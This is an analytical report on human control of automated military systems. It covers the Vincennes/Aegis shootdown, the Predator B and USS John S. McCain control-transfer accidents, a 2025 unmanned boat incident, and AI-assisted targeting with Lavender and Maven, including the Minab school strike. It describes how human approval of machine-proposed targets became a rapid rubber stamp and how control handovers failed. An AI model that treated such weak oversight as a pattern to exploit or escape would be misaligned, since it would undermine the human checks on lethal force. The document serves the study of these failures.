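In transponder signals, "mode" means a type of reply. Any aircraft can send Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent only Mode III, so the Mode II reading that led the crew to identify it as an F-14 must have come from another source.

According to the US Department of Defense report, the Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor questioned transponders with a separate unit, which picked up replies only from a window at a set distance. The window did not follow the airliner when he selected it on his console, and it stayed over the airport for the almost 90 seconds he kept the airliner selected. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a reply from a parked aircraft could have reached the ship and appeared to belong to the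 airliner. Fogarty could not confirm the source, but the main Aegis computer, which attaches each reply to a particular track, never recorded Mode II for Flight 655.

This looks like a small case of mode confusion, if the supervisor thought the window followed the aircraft. It also complicates the idea that the crew distrusted the machine, because their belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a machine reading they accepted. The tactical information coordinator checked, and his second query returned only Mode III. This didn't change his mind or prove him wrong, since Iranian military aircraft had sent every type of code, including civilian ones.

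The track number may also have caused confusion. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474 and soon afterwards relabelled it 4131. The old number then appeared on a different aircraft 110 miles away. At 10:22 one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got the data for that other aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Anyone else who used the old number would have got the same wrong data, and 448 knots is close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner.

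There is little evidence that the renumbering led to the shootdown. The coordinator who reported the descent testified that he noticed the change of number. Fogarty also ruled out a mix-up over the data link between ships, finding that 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. But that finding doesn't cover someone typing in 4474, and the tapes could not show what Rogers, his air defence officer or the tactical action officer called up on their own consoles. The renumbering was a hazard, though nobody can establish whether it misled these three officers.

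### Whether the crew overrode the machine

Aegis could not have identified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of an aircraft, which was "still a matter for human judgment". Its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. People had assigned the track its only two identities, "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14".

Aegis displayed data consistent with an airliner, but much of it was also consistent with a fighter. An Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, and Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400. Military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes, and air corridors covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. The steady climb was the strongest sign of an airliner. Crowe went further and claimed that the sensors had given no clear indication that the aircraft was not an F-14. He had a reason to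 defend the crew, and his first public statements had been badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had described a plane flying at more than 500 mph, diving, and outside its air corridor. But the recorded evidence is consistent with his claim about what Aegis could identify.

The claim that Aegis identified an airliner seems to have been exaggerated as it was repeated. Kahn and colleagues took it from an earlier paper, also led by Kahn, which cites a 2018 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*. Fogarty's investigation contains no such finding. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a Los Angeles Times editorial published soon after the investigation, was closer to the record. It argued that the ship's screens had clearly shown the plane climbing within its corridor at an airliner's speed. This overstates how clear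 the display was, because the large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not show altitude. The officers had to look for it in a small text readout, and Rogers did not normally use his.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice, and in this case the crew had no machine advice about the aircraft's identity to reject. The air defence officer failed to look at his console because he trusted his colleagues, not because he distrusted the console. The usual account is right in a narrower sense, since the crew had better information available and might have spared the airliner by using it.

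Some of the crew of USS Sides, 18 miles away, read the evidence correctly. Two operators saw that the aircraft was sending a civilian code and climbing, and took it for a flight carrying pilgrims. The captain judged that it was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. However, Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was heading towards Vincennes. On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

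Aversion to automation could still cause a wrongful attack if software correctly marked a track as civilian but a crew expecting an attack disbelieved it and fired. Management by consent would not prevent this, because the person who must approve the attack is the one who is wrong. Vincennes shows the same weakness, although its crew did not reject any advice from software. Every step towards firing required a human action, so a control like Patriot's Weapon Safe would have made no difference.

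### Doctrine statements and firing modes

Aegis can also fire without a person's approval. The Navy divides control through doctrine statements, which are rules written in advance. Each tells the software what to do when a track meets set conditions, such as a particular location, speed, course or transponder reply. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, set these statements beside the modes of Patriot:

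| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software helps to identify tracks | IFF, Identification and Drop-Track doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

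A crew can activate the three identification doctrines separately or together, so it can automate one step without automating the next. IFF doctrine queries transponders in a chosen area, Identification doctrine assigns an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile, and Drop-Track doctrine removes false tracks, such as those caused by weather. Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, corresponds to management by consent, and Auto-Special corresponds to management by exception.

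Public documents contain much less about who may activate a doctrine statement, or how a sailor coming on watch can tell which ones are active. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita do not address either question. Fogarty's team had the tapes analysed to find which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled, but the declassified report has nothing under the heading "Combat Systems Doctrine". It does show that Rogers controlled a different kind of doctrine, the crew's written instructions. He signed his own changes to these in January 1988 and later rearranged the watch for the Gulf.

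This gap matters because a crew can lose track of an automatic setting while another control is stopping the weapon from firing, as probably happened before the second Patriot shooting. On 3 July one of the cruiser's close-in guns, a last defence against missiles and aircraft, was in an automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. There is no evidence that the crew misunderstood this, but the arrangement was similar to the Patriot's, and its safety depended on everyone knowing what would happen when they released the hold.

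The crew manually fired the missiles that hit Flight 655. The anti-air warfare coordinator gave the order, the missile supervisor asked for confirmation and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Rogers turned a key. An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner. The outcome would have depended on the conditions in the active statement, and the software would have been using a track that people had already labelled as an assumed enemy.

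### What the Navy changed afterwards

In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to look for a way to make the transponder window follow whichever track an operator selected. Crowe also wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he called for more work on separating vital information from the rest.

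Other recommendations concerned people. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a new position beside him, so a less experienced officer, not yet fully qualified, served as anti-air warfare coordinator. The senior officer also had to handle radio reports, which left him less time to check the aircraft's identity himself. Fogarty recommended strengthening the coordinator's position and relieving the senior officer of the radio. He also proposed exercises with some target drones flying like airliners, close to simulated attackers, and warnings that included an aircraft's position and transponder code so that its pilot could tell the ship was addressing him. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

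Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defence officer for failing to check his information. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Crowe argued that a captain in combat must be able to rely on his subordinates and cannot check every piece of data himself. He still wanted the air defence officers to confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, as the moment of firing approached.

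These measures address faults that the investigation identified, but the report only recommends them and does not show whether the Navy carried them out or whether they worked. The Navy also studied the shootdown in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the programme pointed to the design of the Aegis interface and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It produced an experimental decision aid, which shows that the Navy took the problem seriously, but this does not show that crews at sea make fewer such errors.

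### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that Patriot and Aegis work in very similar ways but that the Army and Navy use them very differently, because of organisational factors including doctrine, staffing, training and certification. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and the Army trained its crews through rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. They conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions and the Navy favoured people's, but accidents happened under both approaches.

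The contrast is useful, though the evidence about training on Vincennes is thin. The evidence cited for the Navy's scepticism about its equipment is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The manual warns that transponder equipment may be faulty, but it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct reply. A crew trained this way could distrust its equipment and still fire on an innocent aircraft.

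The two histories also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of organisation. The accidents happened 15 years apart. The Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, while Vincennes was fighting gunboats when an airliner approached. Patriot's software misclassified an aircraft as a missile, whereas Aegis made no such classification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack, so automatic firing cannot explain all the Army's accidents.

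There is also no count of the occasions on which each service's crews could have fired wrongly and did not, so nobody can calculate which approach fails more often. Counting deaths would favour the Army, whose mistakes killed three people against the Navy's 290, but only because the Navy hit an airliner. In December 2024, a month after the comparison appeared, the Navy had another accident when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both airmen survived.

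The same accidents also support an explanation based on design. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) treats software development choices as central to both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, without denying human error. In 1988 the press had mostly blamed the operators instead, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that did the same. Fogarty judged that Aegis had "functioned as designed", but that design left altitude off the large screens and required an operator to move the transponder window by hand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an ARI policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system enters service. Rogers, for example, was able to rearrange his watch but could not redesign the screens it used.

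## Failed handovers of control: a Predator B in 2006 and USS John S. McCain in 2017

The Patriot and Aegis crews had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. A crew can also lose track of its own machine while passing control between consoles. In 2006 a surveillance drone crashed in Arizona after its pilot changed seats and the new console cut off the engine's fuel. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned in front of a tanker after its steering moved to another station and the crew thought the rudder had failed. Ten sailors died in the collision. Neither crew was using weapons, but the drone was an MQ-9, which the US Air Force flies armed, and the destroyer's class carries the Aegis system. Recordings from both accidents let investigators time each transfer to the second.

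### The Predator B, 25 April 2006

The aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which used it to watch the Mexican border. General Atomics, the manufacturer, flew and maintained it under contract from a ground control station at Libby Army Airfield in Arizona. The fullest account of the crash is the *Brief of Accident* (2007) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

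The station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally a pilot flew the aircraft from the first while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Either console could do the flying, and both had the same levers, but a lever's function depended on which job its console was doing. The condition lever was the dangerous one:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
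|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Locks the iris |
| Back | Engine off, propeller blades turned edge-on to the air | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, a position that would stop the engine as soon as their console was switched to flying the aircraft.

Pilots had reason to expect such a switch. A log in the station listed 16 lock-ups, in which the screens froze, since the previous December. They had affected both consoles, and the log included no data on their causes. Before this flight, a technician had been unable to link the first console to the aircraft. On his supervisor's advice, he swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, which appeared to solve the problem.

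The accident pilot took over at 03:00. Soon afterwards one of his screens went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The checklist required a pilot at each console during the switch, and CBP expected the technician to act as the second one, but the technician did not. The checklist also had five items for the console taking over: turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and match the condition, speed and power levers to those on the old console. The pilot said he had checked the stability system and the ignition, but he did not use the checklist, and in his hurry he did not match the levers. He could still have copied their positions from the old console, even though its screens had frozen.

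When control passed at 03:32:57, the condition lever was in the middle position, which cut off the engine's fuel. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared on the pilot's display. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician took it for the loss of a satellite link. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. That was a natural guess after 16 lock-ups, but the recordings show that data kept arriving from the aircraft for another two minutes.

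The crew then deliberately cut the radio link. A Predator B that loses contact flies a preset route by itself, and the pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet and circle until someone restored the link. But without fuel it could only descend, and the crew needed the radio link to reopen the fuel valve. The backup satellite link could only adjust the autopilot, and the aircraft had already switched that link off to save its battery. The pilot had phoned his instructor for help, and the instructor came from a hangar across the ramp, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong position. By then the aircraft had dropped out of radio range. It hit a hillside at about 03:50, injuring nobody.

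The NTSB named two probable causes, the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. It listed the unresolved lock-ups, poor maintenance procedures and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors. It described the lever's double function in detail but did not include it in either list. Even if the pilot's error began as a slip, forgetting in his haste what the lever did, he then watched the aircraft sink without suspecting the fuel. By then he had a false belief about what his console was doing, which is mode confusion.

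The pilot's training made the error more likely. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever to match, and 27 on the Predator B. The training events he had not completed included the handover procedures, on the ground and in the air. A CBP trainee had approved him verbally on condition that an instructor was present in the station.

The trade magazine AIN (2007) reported that the NTSB issued 22 safety recommendations after the investigation, its first into an accident with an unmanned aircraft. The recommendations went to the Federal Aviation Administration and CBP, according to the summary of the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007). Both documents were written too soon after the accident to show what CBP did about its handovers or whether it helped.

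### USS John S. McCain, 21 August 2017

At 05:24 on 21 August 2017, the tanker Alnic MC struck the left side of the McCain, which was heading for Singapore and overtaking slower ships in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The collision flooded a sleeping compartment, where ten sailors died, and another 48 needed medical treatment. The US Navy's findings, dated 23 October 2017, are in its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The NTSB finished a separate investigation in 2019 and summarised the results in a press release, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019). The boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted all 27 of the NTSB's conclusions.

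The crew steered and set the engines from touch screens. A sailor could steer from the helm, from the lee helm beside it, or from other stations including aft steering, a backup position near the stern. In the computer-assisted steering modes, two people had to act to move control from one station to another, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*. Backup manual mode did not have this safeguard. According to the Navy's report, someone at any other station could take the steering in that mode through a drop-down menu, without any action by the helmsman.

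At 04:36 the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, ordered the crew to change from automatic steering to backup manual mode. The Maritime Executive reports that crews commonly used this mode despite the written guidance.

At 05:19 Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to hold the ship's course while also working the throttles. He divided control to lighten the helmsman's load, ordering a second sailor to take over the throttles at the lee helm. As the crew carried out the order, someone unintentionally moved the steering to the lee helm too. The NTSB thought the steering transfer probably started at the lee helm. The table follows the Navy's timeline.

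| Time | Who had the steering | Who had the engines | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 05:20:39 | Helm | Helm | 230° |
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | Helm | |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | Lee helm (left shaft), helm (right shaft) | 229° at 05:21 |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm, throttles soon unmatched | 216° |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Lee helm, throttles unmatched | 195° |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | Lee helm, throttles unmatched | |
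| 05:23:24 | Helm | Lee helm, throttles matched | 183° |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm, throttles matched | 177° at 05:23:44 |
| 05:23:58 | Collision | | |

The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder against the current. When control of the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder went to the centre and the ship began to drift left. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering. For the next two minutes the crew responded as if the steering had failed. They switched to the standby steering units, sent sailors to aft steering, and changed the ship's lights to signal that it could not manoeuvre. The rudder worked throughout, but nobody realised that the sailor at the lee helm had control of it. In the Navy's timeline, the first order after the transfer to turn right came at 05:23:00, when the tanker was 368 yards away.

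Mismatched throttles made the turn worse. The ship has two propeller shafts, and an operator can "gang" their throttles so that one movement changes both. The throttles were not ganged, and when Sanchez ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft stayed at its old speed for more than a minute, pushing the bow further left. The ship turned about 13 degrees in the minute before the throttle settings diverged and about 22 degrees in the next 56 seconds. The second-in-command noticed that the ship was not slowing as fast as expected, but according to the NTSB nobody was monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

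The sailors sent aft then made another error. According to Naval Safety Command's summary, the sailor who took control at the aft console did not know that it already held an order for 33 degrees of left rudder, so the rudder swung hard left just after the bridge had ordered a turn to the right. The helm took the steering back 15 seconds later, and aft steering took it again 11 seconds after that. The Navy calls this the fifth transfer, although its timeline lists only four. By 05:23:44, 14 seconds before the tanker hit, right rudder had almost stopped the turn.

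Pressing a large red override button on the bridge would have returned steering to the helm. The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed it when the helmsman first reported the problem. According to Professional Mariner, the crew did not fully understand the button and thought it sent control to the aft station.

The false belief about steering explains why the McCain turned, but other problems left it little room to recover. The lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before, and the 14 people on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous day. Against the advice of three of his officers, Sanchez had put off calling the larger, more specialised team that the Navy uses to enter port. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely had he called it in good time. The ship was overtaking the tanker at less than 600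 yards when the helmsman reported the failure, and nobody on the bridge sounded a warning or called the other ship.

The Navy and the NTSB disagreed about where the main fault lay. The Navy cited the crew's loss of awareness, failure to follow the rules of navigation, and poor knowledge of the controls. The NTSB blamed the Navy's lack of oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures, and concluded that the design of the touch-screen system made the errors more likely. The NTSB's account fits the evidence better, including evidence in the Navy's own report, which found that the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. According to the NTSB, the written procedures kept on the bridge did not describe the transfer either.

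### How the crews misread the transfers

The drone pilot knew that he had taken control, because he had chosen to, but he missed the setting that came with the change. The McCain's crew did not know that steering control had moved. An announcement of who held control would have helped the sailors but not the pilot, who already knew.

In each case, the setting at the station that gained control took effect at once. The camera console's iris setting now meant "stop the engine". The lee helm brought the rudder back to the centre, and aft steering applied a left turn that nobody had ordered. It is easy to ignore a setting that has no effect while another station is in charge. The officers at the Patriot command centre probably overlooked the automatic mode in a similar way while the launchers were on standby.

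Both crews also mistook the result for an equipment failure. This was reasonable on the Predator, where equipment had just failed and the pilot attributed the next surprise to the same fault. Nothing had failed on the McCain, but nobody questioned the helmsman's report, and the crew's practised response of sending people to aft steering brought in another station with another hidden setting. When a system can be controlled from several places, a report of lost control may mean that someone else has it. The bridge team had about three minutes to check for this, which takes a few seconds.

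Experience on similar equipment did not protect either crew and may have misled them, because skill on one system makes a person quick to act on the next, even when the same action has a different effect. The Predator B pilot had learned on a console without the troublesome lever. Several of the sailors who controlled the McCain's steering that morning were on temporary loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, whose steering controls were significantly different, and the Navy found that they had not had enough training to make up for the difference. Singapore's investigators also noted the loaned sailors, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

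In both accidents, nobody was in a position to catch the error. The second seat in the drone station was empty. On the McCain, no supervisor had ordered a transfer of steering, so none was waiting for a report that it had happened. Investigators later found from video footage that the steering station and steering mode had changed together at 05:20:39.

### Remedies, and how much evidence there is for them

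The Predator checklist already required the pilot to match the controls before a transfer. The same check would have caught the 33 degrees of left rudder at the McCain's aft console, and the Navy faulted the sailor there for not checking the rudder position first. In both cases matching failed because it depended on a person under pressure remembering to do it. Designers could reduce this dependence on memory, for example by preventing a console from taking control while its fuel lever is in the shut-off position. They could also have arranged the camera functions so that the lever normally rested in the position that keeps the engine running. Either change would probably have saved the Predator, since the pilot's error involved only one lever. The lockout would be a nuisance, and possibly a danger, if the old console had failed completely and the aircraft needed a pilot at once.

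Another remedy is positive acknowledgement, in which control does not move until the person receiving it confirms the transfer. The McCain's system already had a procedure of this kind for the engines. According to a description reproduced in a thread on the gCaptain sailors' forum, *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls*, the sailor at the station taking control acknowledged the transfer and checked it on the screen, and the indicators at both stations then stopped blinking. The two sailors repeated the process for the other shaft. The steps were in the technical manual, but not in the operating procedures at the control stations.

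The NTSB recommended that the Navy add transfer procedures to the bridge instructions, and that helmsmen, lee helmsmen and their supervisor demonstrate a transfer before they qualify. It also recommended that ships with this system stay in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, which would again require two people to transfer steering. The case for this last measure is strong because the unilateral transfer on the McCain depended on the ship being in backup manual mode. But it relies on crews following guidance, and The Maritime Executive's report suggests that they had been ignoring guidance on the same subject before the collision.

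Removing backup manual mode altogether would be more reliable, and would follow Sarter and Woods's advice to airliner designers to have fewer and simpler modes. But if the helm fails, someone at another station must be able to take the steering without waiting for a dead console to respond. A compromise would be to keep the unilateral transfer but sound a distinct alarm at the station that loses control. An alarm that sounded like every other would repeat the Predator's fault. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons similarly requires interfaces to give trained operators clear feedback on the system's status.

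The NTSB also concluded that changing the arrangement of the controls close to other ships had raised the risk of an accident. The Navy noted that nobody had discussed splitting the helm and lee helm at the planning meeting the day before. This suggests a simple remedy, dividing the work before the busy period begins, that crews would still need even with new software or new levers. Sanchez's decision to relieve the helmsman was sensible, but if he had made it half an hour earlier, the crew would have had more room to discover that they had moved the wrong control.

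The Navy's most visible change was to bring back physical throttles on destroyers with the touch-screen system, which it announced in August 2019, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Task & Purpose reported that sailors had overwhelmingly preferred physical controls in a survey, and quoted the NTSB's explanation that such controls give "immediate and tactile feedback to the operator". With two levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel that one is further forward than the other. The Navy planned the first installation for the summer of 2020. According to Professional Mariner's *Navy reverting to physical throttles on destroyers after McCain collision*, DDG 61 was to get the throttles first, and DDG 128 was to be the first new ship built with them. A photograph published by NAVSEA (2023), the Navy command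 that builds and maintains ships, shows an officer at a training meeting on the new throttles in March 2023, so the Navy was still preparing crews for them more than two years after the planned start.

Physical throttles address only part of what happened on the McCain. They should make unmatched shafts much easier to notice, and the mismatch roughly doubled the ship's rate of turn. But they would not have stopped the steering from moving to the lee helm, which started the turn. Physical controls can also be overlooked, as the Predator pilot overlooked a condition lever in plain sight. A lever stays where someone last put it, so when control passes to another station, a lever there may be at a setting that nobody chose for its new function. A designer who puts levers at several stations therefore also has to make the idle ones follow the active ones, or have the system check that they match.

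Evidence that any of this has reduced errors is thin. The survey measured what sailors liked, and the NTSB based its judgment about touch on design principles and one accident. A trial that counted unnoticed transfers or unmatched throttles, with the old screens and with the new controls, would be much more informative. Years without another such collision would prove little, because the McCain's bridge system had operated for years without a major incident while sailors worked around its faults, according to gCaptain. The Navy also reviewed training, maintenance and certification at the same time, and it required watch schedules that keep to the same hours each day so that crews sleep better. Professional Mariner lists these measures but gives no results from them. If handling errors have fallen, it would be hard to tell whether the throttles, the training or better sleep was responsible.

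### The capsized support boat, June 2025

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy exercise, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop first reported the incident the following week in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

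The Naval Information Warfare Systems Command told DefenseScoop that, according to a preliminary investigation, the vessel had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It did not respond when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command, so it is unclear whether the incident involved mode confusion. A sailor might have believed that the vessel was in a mode in which the command would do nothing, or that he was controlling a different vessel. Either mistake would be mode confusion, but a software fault that sent the command by itself would not.

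Later accounts are more definite but rest on no better evidence. In August 2025, Reuters reported on this accident and on another a few weeks later, in which one drone boat ran into a second that had stalled while officials tried to fix a software fault. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. That would be consistent with a confused division of control, but it does not establish one or separate the causes of the two accidents. The Navy and the boats' manufacturers declined to comment.

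The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the June command to "a human participant", which goes further than the Navy's statement. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes a "rogue drone" that capsized a tugboat after escaping human control for three minutes. She gives no source for the three-minute figure, which neither DefenseScoop nor Reuters reported. Her description also suggests that the machine acted on its own, whereas the Navy said the vessel responded to a command sent unintentionally.

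The public record therefore answers few of the questions that investigators answered about the Predator and the McCain. It does not show who could start the engine during the tow, or what the people involved believed about the vessel's state. After the June accident the Navy halted the exercise for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures. It did not describe them, and it has not said whether they include a check that nobody can start the engine of a vessel under tow. Two people told Reuters that after the second accident the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels.

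## AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

Commanders largely chose their own pace when Israel bombed Gaza from October 2023 and the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, unlike the Patriot and Aegis crews, who had minutes or seconds to decide because something was flying towards them. Officers in both campaigns used decision support systems that proposed targets for a person to approve, so a human was formally in the loop. Accounts from inside both militaries describe approvals that took seconds or relied on records nobody had checked.

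These accounts are harder to test than those of the earlier accidents. Investigators of the Vincennes and McCain accidents had recordings and published timelines. Public information about AI targeting comes mostly from unnamed officials talking to journalists, and the two governments dispute parts of it or decline to comment.

### Lavender in Gaza

*‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call in April 2024, describes an AI system that marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential bombing targets. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war and that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

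According to a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers general permission to adopt Lavender's lists without having to find out why the machine had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was a man. The system reportedly made errors up to 10% of the time, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

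The 10% presumably refers to the people on the list. If Lavender had wrongly marked a tenth of everyone it examined, and it examined most of Gaza's roughly one million adults, the list would have been far longer than 37,000. A 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 people on the list were wrongly marked. The number of wrongful attacks is unknown because the list contained potential targets. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have checked all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The check described would have caught a woman wrongly marked by Lavender, but not a male civilian.

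In a statement to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its sources' accounts (Fortune, 2024), the Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The military and Abraham's sources disagree about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the approval procedure are easier to reconcile, because the military cited what its directives require and the officers described what people did in the early weeks. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each name even though the directives required an independent examination. Records of how long each approval took and what the officer opened on screen could show whether this happened, but the army has not published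 any. For now, the 37,000 names, the 10% and the 20 seconds rest on the accounts of Abraham's sources. Because the military denies the practice, it has no correction to report, so it is unclear whether officers later spent more time on each name.

If the sources are right, automation bias explains only part of what happened. According to a news report carried by Nordot, they said that the army treated the machine's output "as if it were a human decision". That sounds like excessive trust, but an officer who skips a check because his superiors have told him he may is following policy. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse" fits better, since the people who set up the work had reduced the operator's role to almost nothing.

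According to the same report's sources, commanders also accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level Hamas member, and as many as 100 to kill a Hamas commander. These limits had nothing to do with the software. An officer could have correctly verified that a man was a junior militant and still have killed 15 bystanders within the rules, however accurate Lavender was.

### What Maven did in Iran

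The American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for sorting through drone footage. The software company Palantir developed it into the Maven Smart System, which now covers most of the work between receiving intelligence and ordering an attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) relays a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and proposes a plan of attack, including the weapon. A commander who once consulted eight or nine systems can now select a target and a strike package by clicking on one screen.

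In late 2024 Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of the system. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

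US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports, citing earlier coverage, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These may not all be the same targets, because planners could have rejected some suggestions and added targets of their own. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit within 38 days.

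According to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI helped people sift data while humans had the final say over what to attack and when. There is no good evidence against this. The reporting about Iran concerns how much people could know about a target when they approved it.

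Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, partly because they assessed how each target served the aims of the operation. Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). This speed helps against an enemy who moves his launchers, but it also removes hours in which someone might have looked at a photograph and questioned what the building was.

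### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times, the most recent of three accounts, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Klare reports over 170 dead, and ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reports 182, including 168 students and 14 teachers.

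The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, a wall separated it from the compound and it had its own entrance. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The US military still had the site on record as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

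At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change and logged remarks about it in 2019. The digital tool the analyst used was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the remarks never reached the people who chose the target. Analysts also reviewed the building several times without updating the record. According to The Decoder, the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already ten or twenty years old.

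Before the war, Central Command's staff had to finalise a long target list quickly because the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. The Minab site went into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", according to the Los Angeles Times.

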